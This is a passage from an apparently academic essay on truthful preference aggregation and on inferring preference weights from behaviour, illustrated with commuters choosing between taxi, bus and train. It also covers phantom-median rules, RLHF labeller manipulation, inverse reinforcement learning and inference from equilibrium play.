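When preferences are single-peaked, the planner can ask for each traveller's favourite, order the answers along the front and choose the median. Suppose P, Q and Y name the taxi, the bus and the train respectively, so the group takes the bus. P would prefer the taxi, but naming the bus changes nothing, and naming the train makes the group take the train. Y can likewise change the outcome only to the taxi, which Y likes less than the bus, and Q already has its favourite. In general, agents can shift the median only by reporting a favourite on the far side of it,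 which moves the outcome away from what they want.

If the planner averages the reported weights, P can gain by misreporting. The bus is the best option for weights between 0.7 and about 0.87, and the mean of the true weights, 0.733, falls in that range. If P reports 0.3 instead of 0.5, the mean drops to 0.667 and the group takes the taxi, which is worth 2 more to P than the bus. Using the median of the reported weights, 0.75, instead of the mean would be enough to fix this, because a higher weight never moves a traveller's favourite option towards the taxi.

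Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 what other truthful rules exist for single-peaked preferences along a line. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates his theorem for rules that treat all agents alike and respond continuously to reports. With n agents, every such rule is the median of their n reports and n + 1 "phantom" votes that the planner fixes in advance. Phantoms at opposite ends cancel out, and the rest tilt the result. Adding two phantom votes for the taxi would mean that P, Q and Y take a slower mode only if all three want one.

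The median does not reflect how strongly each agent cares. Suppose two travellers have a weight of 0.71 and a third has a weight of 0.1. The first two prefer the bus to the taxi by 0.1 each, and the third prefers the taxi by 6. The median is the bus, which gives the group 5.8 less total utility than the taxi. With VCG payments, the group would take the taxi. An honest vote also reveals only a range for the voter's weight.

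Even so, the median does better than random dictatorship for P, Q and Y. Choosing one of the three travellers as dictator with equal chances gives an average cost of 7.33 and time of 19. The bus is better on both, so all three prefer it to the random choice.

### Non-linear utilities bring the problem back

A non-linear utility function also gives a single peak on a concave front if increasing an objective never lowers utility and a mixture of two return vectors is always at least as good as the worse of the two. One example is the utility function of a traveller who wants every trip to take at most 20 units of time.

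An agent who prefers lopsided results can gain by lying when the rule picks the median. Suppose an agent adds the squares of two payoffs, like the first player in the game without an equilibrium under SER. This agent values (3.1, 1) at 10.6, (2.1, 2.1) at 8.8 and (1, 3) at 10. If two others name (2.1, 2.1) and (1, 3) as their favourites and the agent honestly names (3.1, 1), the median is (2.1, 2.1). If the agent names (1, 3) instead, the median becomes (1, 3), and the agent gets 10 instead of 8.8.

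If the planner can't rule out any continuous, increasing utility function, the only rules that always make truthful reporting optimal are again dictatorships. Moreno proves this in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic* for rules that can produce three or more undominated outcomes. In the example of the taxi, the bus and the train, no option beats another on both cost and time, so every ranking of the three fits some increasing utility function. Knowing only that people like to save money and time therefore excludes no ranking, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

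### Three or more objectives

With a third objective, such as emissions, the Pareto front is usually a surface and has no simple middle. The planner could try taking the median of each coordinate separately. This is truthful when the planner can set each coordinate independently and each agent has single-peaked preferences on each coordinate that don't depend on the others. A group choosing both an office temperature and a weekly meeting time might meet these conditions, but competing objectives don't. If three agents' favourite payoffs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Replacing it with any of the three favourites would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

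A planner can avoid this by fixing one objective in advance. If emissions are fixed, the remaining trade-off between cost and time is a curve again, and choosing the median along it is truthful for linear utilities. But the group then can't choose a different level of emissions even if everyone wants to.

Barberà and Jackson, in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions for Economies with Pure Public Goods*, observe that with a single public good, convex preferences are just single-peaked ones and many truthful rules exist. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proves that every truthful mechanism is dictatorial once the decision has more than one dimension. He assumes that preferences are continuous and convex, and he obtains a similar result when agents also always prefer more.

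Zhou's theorem does not apply directly to linear utilities, even though they are continuous and convex. The theorem requires a mechanism to be truthful for a rich class of convex preferences, and linear ones are a small part of that class. A rule that agents with some curved preferences could manipulate may still be truthful when every agent's utility is linear. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, confirm that linear preferences alone do not meet Zhou's richness assumptions, even in the version of his theorem that needs only certain preferences, such as a broad class of quadratic ones.

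They also give a truthful rule for linear agents that is not a dictatorship. The planner takes a fixed weighted average of the agents' favourite outcomes. Each agent's report affects only its own term in the average, so it does best by naming its true favourite. Commuters could do this by taking turns to choose the group's mode of travel. The argument would fail if their utility functions were non-linear and applied to the monthly average, because they might then use their own days to offset the others' choices. The rule is wasteful on a strictly concave front, because the average of different favourites lies below the front, just as the average of 7.33 and 19 was worse than the bus.

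If the planner must choose an outcome on the frontier itself, it can no longer use the average. Chen and Wang prove that in this case, with two or more dimensions, any truthful rule that picks an outcome whenever everyone agrees it is best must be a dictatorship. Their agents' utilities are linear but may point in any direction, so some agents prefer less of an objective to more. The frontier is then a closed curve or surface, and a closed curve has no endpoints between which to take a median. If weights must be non-negative, only part of the frontier is relevant. With two objectives that part is an arc, so the median works. With three or more, Chen and Wang's theorem doesn't show whether a truthful rule must be a dictatorship, because its proof relies on agents with exactly opposite preferences, which non-negative weights rule out.

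Requiring full efficiency has a similar effect in some settings with linear utilities. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) cites a theorem that when two agents divide several goods, any truthful and fully efficient mechanism gives one agent everything. In that setting, more for one agent always means less for the other, whereas commuters who share a journey receive the same vector and partly agree about how good it is.

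Lotteries make slightly more truthful rules possible. In *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (2026), Chen and Wang allow the planner to choose a point on a sphere at random. Each agent has a favourite direction, values an outcome by how closely it aligns with that direction, and can have any degree of risk aversion. Random dictatorship is the only truthful rule that is efficient whenever the agents have at most three different favourites. If the rule must be efficient only when they have at most two, other truthful rules exist in four or more dimensions.

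Chen and Wang's rule can remove the risk of random dictatorship without changing the average value each agent gets. For example, when three agents' favourites lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, random dictatorship gives each agent a value of 1 with probability one third and −½ otherwise, an average of 0. Chen and Wang's rule picks a random direction at right angles to the plane, so each agent always gets exactly 0.

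### Dividing a budget

Dividing a budget among projects by vote resembles choosing preference weights, because budget shares, like weights, are non-negative and sum to one. Freeman and colleagues assume that each voter has an ideal division and dislikes any other in proportion to its *ℓ1 distance* from the ideal, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all projects. Averaging the proposals rewards exaggeration, as averaging the commuters' weights did.

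Minimising the total distance to all the proposals is truthful, but it heavily favours majorities. If 100 voters want the whole budget to go to one school and 99 want it to go to another, the first school gets all of it. Freeman and colleagues instead add n + 1 phantom votes for each project, take the median, and move the phantoms upwards together until the medians sum to one. They prove that every such "moving phantom" rule is truthful, even though the reports affect how far the phantoms move.

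One member of this family spaces the phantoms evenly between 0 and a rising upper limit. If three voters each want all the money for a different project, the reports for any one project are 1, 0 and 0, and their plain median is 0. When the limit reaches 1, the phantoms have raised each median to one third, so the shares add up to 1. Whenever each voter wants everything spent on one project, this rule divides the money in proportion to the number of supporters. No moving phantom rule can do that and also be Pareto optimal. Some truthful rules fall outside the family, and *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) looks for reasonable ones.

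These results do not carry over to linear utilities. A voter with a linear utility over budget shares would want all the money to go to one project, whereas Freeman and colleagues' voters want a particular balance and mind overspending on a project as much as underspending. Moving phantoms also stop being truthful if voters have more general single-peaked preferences, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022).

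Dividing up the preference weights themselves in this way, and then choosing the best option for the resulting weights, can give agents a reason to lie, because they care about the option chosen and not about the distance between the group's weights and their own. Suppose the options are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an agent has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Group weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4 are at a distance of 0.6 from the agent's and lead to the third option, which is worth 0.1 to the agent. Group weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 are further away, at 0.8, but lead to the second option, which is worth 0.4. The agent would therefore lie to get the second set of group weights instead of the first.

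### Bargaining with reported utilities

Rădulescu and colleagues suggested that agents might negotiate improvements on a default compromise. An arbitrator who settles the negotiation by a formula needs the agents' utility functions, which the agents can misstate. John Nash's bargaining solution, the best-known formula, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement.

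Suppose two agents divide one unit of a good by maximizing the product of their reported utilities. One has a utility of √x for a share x, and the other's utility equals its share. If both are honest, the product √x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/3, but the first agent can get half by claiming that its utility also equals its share. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two agents divide a single good and both have concave utilities (extra units are never worth more than earlier ones), claiming a linear utility is a dominant strategy. The agents then split the good equally whatever their true preferences.

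Their agents lie about how quickly extra amounts of the good lose value to them, and with a single good they have no weights to misreport. Joel Sobel's 1981 study of bargaining over several goods is closer to the multi-objective case. He found that misreporting can lead to the division that a competitive market would reach if both agents had equal budgets and acted on their true preferences. The lies therefore need not harm the outcome, but an arbitrator who believed the reports would still learn the wrong utility functions.

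### Labellers who want to steer a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers whose rewards are linear in known features of an answer, such as politeness or length, with coefficients that may be negative. The developer estimates each labeller's coefficients from comparisons and trains a model to maximise the total reward.

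Suppose one labeller has coefficients (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). If both labellers report honestly, A's total is 1 and B's is ¾, so the model learns to give A, which is worth ½ to the first labeller. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), A's total falls to ½ and the model learns to give B, which is worth ¾ to that labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off labeller can be manipulated in the same way. In the worst case, a single labeller can reduce total welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about but that its preferred answer happens to have.

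They then prove that with k labellers, no truthful method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. The proof gives each answer a feature of its own. A linear reward can then put any value on each answer, so linearity excludes no rankings and the impossibility theorems apply. For example, each labeller might have a different favourite answer, while all of them like the same second choice almost as much. Picking a dictator's favourite then satisfies one labeller, whereas the shared second choice would nearly satisfy all k.

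To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box. Their method estimates each labeller's coefficients, surrounds each estimate with a margin of error, and takes the median coefficient for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. In a box, the best model sets each feature to its upper or lower limit depending only on the sign of the median, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

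If the reported coefficients were known exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. With n comparisons per labeller and d features, estimation errors let a labeller gain at most about √(d/n) by lying, times a factor that is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible models poorly. With k labellers, the welfare loss is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with a similar coverage factor on the second term. Welfare should therefore approach the optimum as labellers are added, provided the number of comparisons per labeller grows fast enough.

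The first term in that bound relies on the median labeller's coefficient approaching the average one. This fails when opinions are skewed. If 60% of people mildly like a feature (coefficient 0.1) and 40% strongly dislike it (coefficient −1), the average is −0.34, but the median stays at 0.1 however many labellers take part. The box assumption also excludes the commuters' problem. If the group could set cost and time independently, everyone would agree on the cheapest and fastest journey.

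*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box with a weaker condition. It treats a model's job as a long list of queries, each a choice between two answers, and assumes that linear utilities add up across queries. The planner can then hold a separate vote on each query. An agent's vote on one query doesn't affect the others, so voting honestly is best on every query. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single model can usually imitate it by varying its answers in the right proportions.

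Their formula also bears on ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels without recording who gave them. If the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, the model's effect on welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn labeller chose the answer to each query. Pooled RLHF is therefore truthful when labellers always choose the answer they prefer. But real labellers choose less consistently when they care less, so one with a weak preference could gain influence by pretending to be certain. The manipulations that Kleine Buening and colleagues found are more serious because the methods they examined estimate how strongly each person feels and give stronger feelings more weight.

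*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that when the reward model has no information about what lies behind people's differences, pooled comparisons act like a Borda count, which awards points by rank. Labellers then have a reason to misreport if the model has to pick one best answer from three or more, as one would expect from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

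Voting query by query shares the median's weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can fall short of the best total welfare by an arbitrarily large factor when a few people have a great deal at stake and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They then fitted linear preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible welfare in all four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how strongly they felt and much less in which option they favoured. These calculations assume that the recorded choices are honest, so they measure how much welfare is lost by using a truthful rule, but not how often people would lie under other rules.

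## Theory: what behaviour reveals when nobody is hiding

An observer who can't rely on reports can still watch what agents do. We assume for now that each agent does whatever is best for it, without considering what the observer might learn. Even then, the observer can infer only a range of preference weights from a choice among a few options.

### From choices to ranges of weights

Suppose a traveller commutes alone. The taxi is worth −(10 + 10w) and the train −(30 − 25w), so the two tie at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. The traveller takes the taxi below that weight and the train above it. X, with a weight of 0.7, takes the train, so an observer who knows the fares and times can infer that X's weight is at least 0.57. If someone then offers to share a taxi, the threshold rises to 0.8 and X accepts, so the observer can infer that X's weight is between 0.57 and 0.8. Y takes the train both times,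 so Y's weight is at least 0.8.

What an observer can infer from a train journey thus depends on whether X would otherwise have taken a taxi alone or shared one. In the commuting game that depends on Y, so the observer also has to know what X expected Y to do. If X thinks Y will take a taxi with probability q, X expects a taxi to cost 20 − 10q, and the threshold becomes 4/(7 − 2q). X takes a taxi only if q is at least 0.64. An observer who sees X on the train but doesn't know what X expected can conclude only that the weight is at least 4/7.

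Varying the options narrows the range of possible weights. A traveller who can pay c more to save t units of time accepts if w is below t/(c + t). X refuses to pay 1 to save 2 but pays 1 to save 3, so w is between 0.67 and 0.75. An observer who can choose the offers can halve the range each time, and ten offers are enough to find a weight to within 0.001. Without that control, the observer has to wait for fares and timetables to change. With more than two objectives, each choice of r over r′ gives one inequality, w·(r − r′) ≥ 0, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides.

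An agent's utility function can be easier to infer when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose X's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. X then picks the shared taxi over the train 92% of the time. The log of those odds, 2.5, equals the difference in utility, 20 − 25w, so the observer can solve for w = 0.7. If the observer doesn't know how noisy X's choices are, they need a second equation, which they can get from how often X picks the train over a solo taxi.

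Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim a general version of this. If differences between return vectors span all the objectives, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. They only sketch their proofs, and their data are answers to comparison questions rather than everyday behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, but warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

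### One optimum of a non-linear utility function

Under SER, a traveller with a non-linear utility function may prefer to mix modes. Splitting the month between the shared taxi and the train gives average costs and times on the line 4c + t = 50, along which each unit of money saved adds 4 units of time. If a traveller with a smooth utility function chooses to take each mode on half of all days, averaging (7.5, 20), they must value a unit of money at exactly 4 units of time at that point. Otherwise a slightly different mix would be better. This rate corresponds to a weight of 0.8 on cost, but only near (7.5, 20).

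Very different utility functions share this optimum. One traveller might minimise 32c² + 3t², where c is the average cost and t the average journey time. Another might want the cheapest month in which the average journey takes at most 20. Both take the train on half their days, though the second has no local trade-off rate, because the utility function jumps at the limit. To tell them apart, the observer needs a second set of options. If the train fare drops from 5 to 2, for example, the first traveller takes the train on about 60% of days, while the second still takes it on half.

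### Afriat's theorem and recoverability

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat considered a consumer who repeatedly chooses from sets of options bounded by straight lines, as a shopper does when prices and income change. His theorem gives a condition under which some utility function explains all the choices.

The condition, now usually called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, forbids cycles. Suppose a traveller can have any average cost c and time t with 4c + t ≥ 50 in March, and any with 2c + t ≥ 30 in April. They choose (5, 30) in March and (13, 4) in April. In March they could have had something better than (13, 4) on both objectives, so their choice implies that they prefer (5, 30) to (13, 4). In April they could have had something better than (5, 30) on both, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function that always favours less cost and time allows both choices.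 The condition also rules out longer cycles of this kind.

If the choices pass, Afriat's theorem constructs a utility function that explains them. Write each chosen return vector as r_s and the slope of that month's line as p_s, which is (4, 1) in March. The observer looks for numbers U_s and positive numbers λ_s such that, for every pair of months,

U_k ≤ U_s + λ_s p_s·(r_k − r_s).

They exist exactly when the data satisfy the condition, and they give the utility function

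u(r) = min over s of [U_s + λ_s p_s·(r − r_s)].

Each month has a linear function with its own local weights, and a vector's utility is the lowest value these functions give it. This utility function is continuous, increasing and concave, so we can never tell from choices over straight-line option sets that an agent's utility function isn't concave.

The theorem leaves much of the utility function undetermined. Suppose the traveller instead chooses (7.5, 20) in March and (7, 16) in April. With both λs set to 1 and the utility of the March choice set to 0, the April choice may have any utility from 5 to 6. If it is 5, the constructed function ranks (7.5, 18.5) above (7, 20). If it is 6, the order is reversed, though both functions fit the choices in both months equally well.

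Observing choices from more option sets reduces the disagreement. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1977 that a consumer's choices at every combination of prices and income uniquely determine the consumer's preferences. His result assumes continuous, convex preferences and a regularity condition that limits how abruptly choices change with income. To identify a commuter's preferences this way, an observer would need to know the commuter's choices from lines of every slope and every distance from the origin.

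Convexity matters here because some agents rank lopsided outcomes highly. One player might add two payoffs and another might add their squares. From almost any straight-line option set, both make the same choice, putting everything into whichever payoff they can get more of. Yet the first prefers (2, 2) to (3, 0) and the second prefers (3, 0), so a direct choice between those two vectors would tell them apart.

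Even complete data under SER reveal only how the agent ranks average return vectors, and any increasing transformation of u produces the same ranking. The ranking is enough if the observer only wants to predict choices. Under ESR, choices between lotteries over trips reveal more, because they determine u up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues note this, and it is the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

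### When the reward is unknown as well

Most work on inferring preferences from behaviour starts with less information. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer sees an agent act in a sequence of situations and tries to estimate the reward it pursues. Nobody tells the observer that the agent cares about cost and time, or how much of each a journey involves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action optimal.

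Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's reward remains when the observer has unlimited data. If the agent errs in a known way, as in the Bradley-Terry model, two kinds of change to the reward leave the agent's behaviour the same. The first, *potential shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Without discounting, this could add a bonus of 5 for reaching the station and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. If a train is late half the time, the reward for a late arrival can fall by any amount as long as the reward for a punctual one rises equally.

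A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, because its behaviour fits any reward function that makes the same actions optimal, regardless of how much worse the other actions are. In situations the agent never reaches, the reward could be almost anything that doesn't give the agent a reason to go there.

All of this matters a great deal if conditions change, although an observer who only wants to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same environment can ignore it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the results differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give any average reward in the new one. If the railway became more punctual, such an estimate might be useless for predicting who would switch to it.

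Knowing the return vectors removes most of these ambiguities when utility is linear. The weights sum to one, which rules out a reward of zero and any change of scale. The observer can't shift reward between late and punctual trains, because the time each takes is known and the same weight applies to both. The weight also applies to journeys the agent has never made. If X's weight lies between 0.57 and 0.8, X will refuse any offer with a threshold below 0.57 and accept any with a threshold above 0.8, in any city. The observer still doesn't know where in that range the weight lies, and further choices can't narrow the range if all weights rank the available options the same way. If every extra unit of cost came with one extra unit of time, for example, all travellers would make the same choices.

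These theorems don't apply directly when the utility function is non-linear, because the utility of a whole trip is no longer a sum of rewards for its parts. Under ESR, the observer can solve this by treating the cost and time so far as part of the traveller's situation. Under SER that isn't enough, because the value of one trip depends on all the other trips it is averaged with.

### Preferences and mistakes

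So far we have assumed that the observer knows how agents turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour.

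If the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans, any reward function fits any behaviour. The person's planner could ignore the reward and produce whatever the person did. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can account for that behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any course of action the observer takes on the person's behalf, some reward function that the observer can't exclude makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

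Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that the simplest pairs include absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. A sensible account of a human being, by contrast, would need a lot of detail about particular biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

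This last step is the least secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that sensible pairs are longer. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much, since a similar one would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions. Physicists can accept a bad split as long as it predicts correctly. The absurd pairs also predict behaviour correctly, but they do harm when somebody uses the reward to decide what is good for the person.

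Another response is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 on simulated agents with known biases. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss of accuracy from using a planner that could be learned outweighed the benefit. Their method also needed either tasks in which the reward was known or an initial assumption that the agent was close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann expected some such assumption to be necessary. They observe that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

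The commuter example already makes two assumptions of this kind, that travellers dislike cost and delay and that they choose what they like best. The first rules out the mirror image and the person who wants nothing, but not ordinary errors. If X wrongly believes that a shared taxi takes 20 units of time, X values it at −13 and takes the train, which X values at −12.5. An observer who assumes that X knows the timetable will conclude that X's weight is at least 0.8. Public return vectors therefore help the observer only if the agents know them too.

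### Inferring utilities from equilibrium play

When several agents act together, the observer usually assumes they have reached a Nash equilibrium. The observer can then treat each agent's action as a choice from the options the others leave available.

| What the observer sees | X's weight | Y's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the taxi | At most 0.8 | At most 0.8 |
| Both take the train | At least 4/7 | At least 4/7 |
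| X takes the taxi, Y the train | At most 4/7 | At least 0.8 |

X and Y, who have weights of 0.7 and 0.95, both take the train. The observer can infer that each weight is at least 0.57, but not that X and Y disagree about sharing a taxi.

Two travellers with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 might do the same. Each would share a taxi if the other did, but neither wants to pay for one alone, so both taking the taxi and both taking the train are equilibria. They would both be happier in the taxi. An observer who saw them on the train and assumed that a pair always settles on its best outcome would wrongly conclude that at least one of them prefers the train.

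Multiple equilibria cause more trouble when the observer doesn't know the return vectors. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. An observer who sees both hunt the stag can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. The reward when both hunt hares could be anything. The observer might infer a game in which hunting the stag is always best, and miss the risk that makes the real game difficult. Requiring the estimate to reproduce all the equilibria of the original game would prevent this, but finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general.

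Freihaut and Ramponi study agents whose choices are noisy. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each agent chooses better actions more often, given how often the others choose theirs. An observer who knows the level of noise can recover each action's average reward over what the other agents do, but not the reward for each combination of actions, because there are more of these rewards than equations. Recovering them requires extra structure. If the game is zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each reward is the sum of separate contributions from each agent's action, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant.

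The commuters' fares don't split up in this way, since the price of a taxi depends on what both do. But with known return vectors the average is enough. If X takes a taxi with frequency p and Y with frequency q, the Bradley-Terry model gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 20 − (35 − 10q)w,

and the observer can solve for w. In equilibrium with Y, X takes a taxi on about 1% of trips, which yields a weight of 0.7. Y takes one only about once in 500,000 trips, so in practice the observer will never see it. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the data needed has the same weakness. It grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action.

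Noise of this kind does not guarantee a single equilibrium, although they say it does. With two travellers at a weight of 0.7 and choices twice as sensitive to utility, there is one equilibrium in which both take the taxi more than 99% of the time and another in which they almost never do. The observer can still infer the weight from either, because the equation uses only the frequencies that occur, but it is harder to predict what the pair will do after a change in fares.

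Like the commuter example, several recent papers use known features and unknown weights. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) gives each player its own weights on features of the joint action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) provides a necessary and sufficient condition for noisy equilibrium play to identify such weights. The observed frequencies must give enough independent equations, much as one traveller's choices must involve more than one rate of exchange. According to *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), a computer can find parameters that explain an equilibrium in polynomial time if the game has a suitable form.

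*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) allows behaviour that is only close to equilibrium and lets the conditions and available actions vary between observations. The utilities must be linear in the unknown parameters but can be nonlinear in the actions. This would cover a traveller who minimises a weighted sum of squared cost and squared time, as long as the observer already knows that both terms are squared.

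In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) try to estimate every payoff that fits the players' behaviour instead of choosing one. They find that this can be impossible if the players are in exact equilibrium. Suppose Y always takes the train. If X does too, X's weight can be anything from 4/7 upwards. But if X takes a taxi even once in a million trips, an exact equilibrium requires X to be indifferent between the two, so the weight must be exactly 4/7. However many train journeys the observer sees, they can't rule out a sufficiently rare taxi ride, so they can never be confident of being near the right set.

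The problem goes away if the observer knows that players use every action in their strategy with at least some minimum probability, or if the observer lets each player fall short of its best response by a small amount α. With α = 0.01, a traveller who takes a taxi once in a thousand trips could have any weight between 0.57 and 0.86, and the upper limit rises smoothly to 1 as taxi rides become rarer. A smaller α assumes that players are closer to perfectly rational, but it requires more data, in proportion to 1/α.

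### When there is no equilibrium to observe

All these methods need an equilibrium to exist. If agents may randomise, one always does for linear utilities, and for any utility function under ESR. Under SER with non-linear utilities, there may be none, as in the earlier game where the first player wants a lopsided average and the second a balanced one. An observer who fits an equilibrium to those players' behaviour is wrongly assuming that they reached one.

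A common alternative is to assume that agents learn well enough to have no regret, meaning that none could have done much better over the whole period by repeating a single action. Denis Nekipelov and colleagues used this assumption in 2015 to estimate what advertisers were willing to pay in online auctions. The assumption fails in this game as well. In any run of the game, the first player could have moved the average of each payoff at least 1 away from the balanced value of 2 by always playing "left" or always playing "right". The second player could have brought each average within 0.5 of 2 with a fixed action. The actual averages can't be both that far from 2 and that close to it, so at least one player always has substantial regret.

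Rădulescu and colleagues show that a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, can still exist in this game. The mediator always recommends "middle" to the second player, and recommends "left" to the first with probability 0.75 and "right" otherwise. Neither player gains by disobeying if each judges its average payoff given the recommendation it received. If they average over all recommendations instead, the equilibrium disappears. To use this equilibrium, an observer would have to know what the mediator said and whether the players average over all trips or only those with the same recommendation.

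Without a mediator, the observer can still study one player at a time. If the second player restores the balance whenever the first upsets it, this reveals that the second player prefers balance, even if play never settles down. The observer then needs a model of how each player reacts to the other's recent behaviour, including how far back each player looks.

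## Theory: what behaviour reveals when agents know they are watched

Suppose X finds out that the planner will use past trips to decide how the pair travels from now on. X's trips still take X to work, but they now also influence the planner's decision, just as a reported weight would. The planner's method of inference and rule for choosing together turn X's actions into an outcome, so they form a mechanism, even though nobody asks X a question.

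The revelation principle therefore also applies when a planner infers preferences from behaviour instead of asking for them. It holds for equilibria as well as for dominant strategies, so a truthful mechanism could produce any equilibrium outcome that such inference leads to. Estimating utility functions from behaviour, the fallback that Rădulescu and colleagues suggested, thus doesn't avoid the problem when the agents know how the planner will use the estimates.

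The principle normally assumes that the designer commits to the rules first. *Coarse Screening* (2026) notes that it applies to a seller who gathers information about a buyer because the seller commits before seeing the buyer's report. A planner who decides what to do only after looking at X's trips has made no commitment. But this planner can't do better than one who can commit, because the one who can commit could promise to do whatever the other would do in equilibrium.

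### A misleading taxi ride

The planner knows that Y's weight on cost is 0.95 and watches X travel alone once. X's choice shows whether X's weight is above or below the 4/7 threshold. The planner estimates X's weight as the midpoint of the range on that side, which is the best guess if all weights were equally likely initially, and averages it with Y's weight. As before, the pair takes the taxi if the mean is below 0.8.

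| X's solo trip | Implied range for X | Midpoint | Mean with Y | Planner's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train (honest) | 4/7 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | Train |
| Taxi alone | 0 to 4/7 | 0.29 | 0.62 | Shared taxi |

The solo taxi is worth −17 to X and the train −12.5, so X loses 4.5 by pretending. Each later trip in the shared taxi is worth 2.5 more to X than the train. After one shared trip, X is still 2 worse off than if X had been honest, and after the second, X is 0.5 better off. Over ten shared trips, X gains 20.5 from the pretence and Y loses 37.5.

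Other travellers would do this too. A traveller with weight w loses 35w − 20 by taking the taxi alone instead of the train, and gains 20 − 25w from each shared taxi ride. With ten shared trips to come, everyone with a weight below about 0.77 takes the taxi alone. A planner who understands this should infer from a solo taxi ride only that the weight is below about 0.77, not that it is below 4/7. The inference is then correct again, but the new midpoints, 0.39 and 0.89, lead to the same decisions as the old ones, so X still gets the taxi.

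In the equivalent truthful mechanism, X reports a weight and, if it is below 0.77, must take one taxi alone before the shared trips begin. X has no reason to lie, but the mechanism is still poor by the planner's measure, because the taxi raises the pair's total utility only if X's weight is below 0.65.

### Counting the cost of pretending

The solo taxi ride is a kind of payment, because X gives up 4.5 to change the planner's decision, whereas X gave up nothing by making a false report. The fair comparison is therefore with truthful mechanisms that can also impose losses on agents, which can do more than rules that only count votes or take medians.

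In principle the planner could set the loss from pretending at the right level. Suppose the planner watches 14 solo trips before every 10 shared ones, and chooses the shared taxi only if X took a taxi on all 14. X would have to give up 63 to gain 25, so X takes the train. Only travellers with a weight below about 0.65 choose the taxi, which is what the planner wants. A traveller near that threshold would give up about as much by pretending as Y loses, as with a VCG payment.

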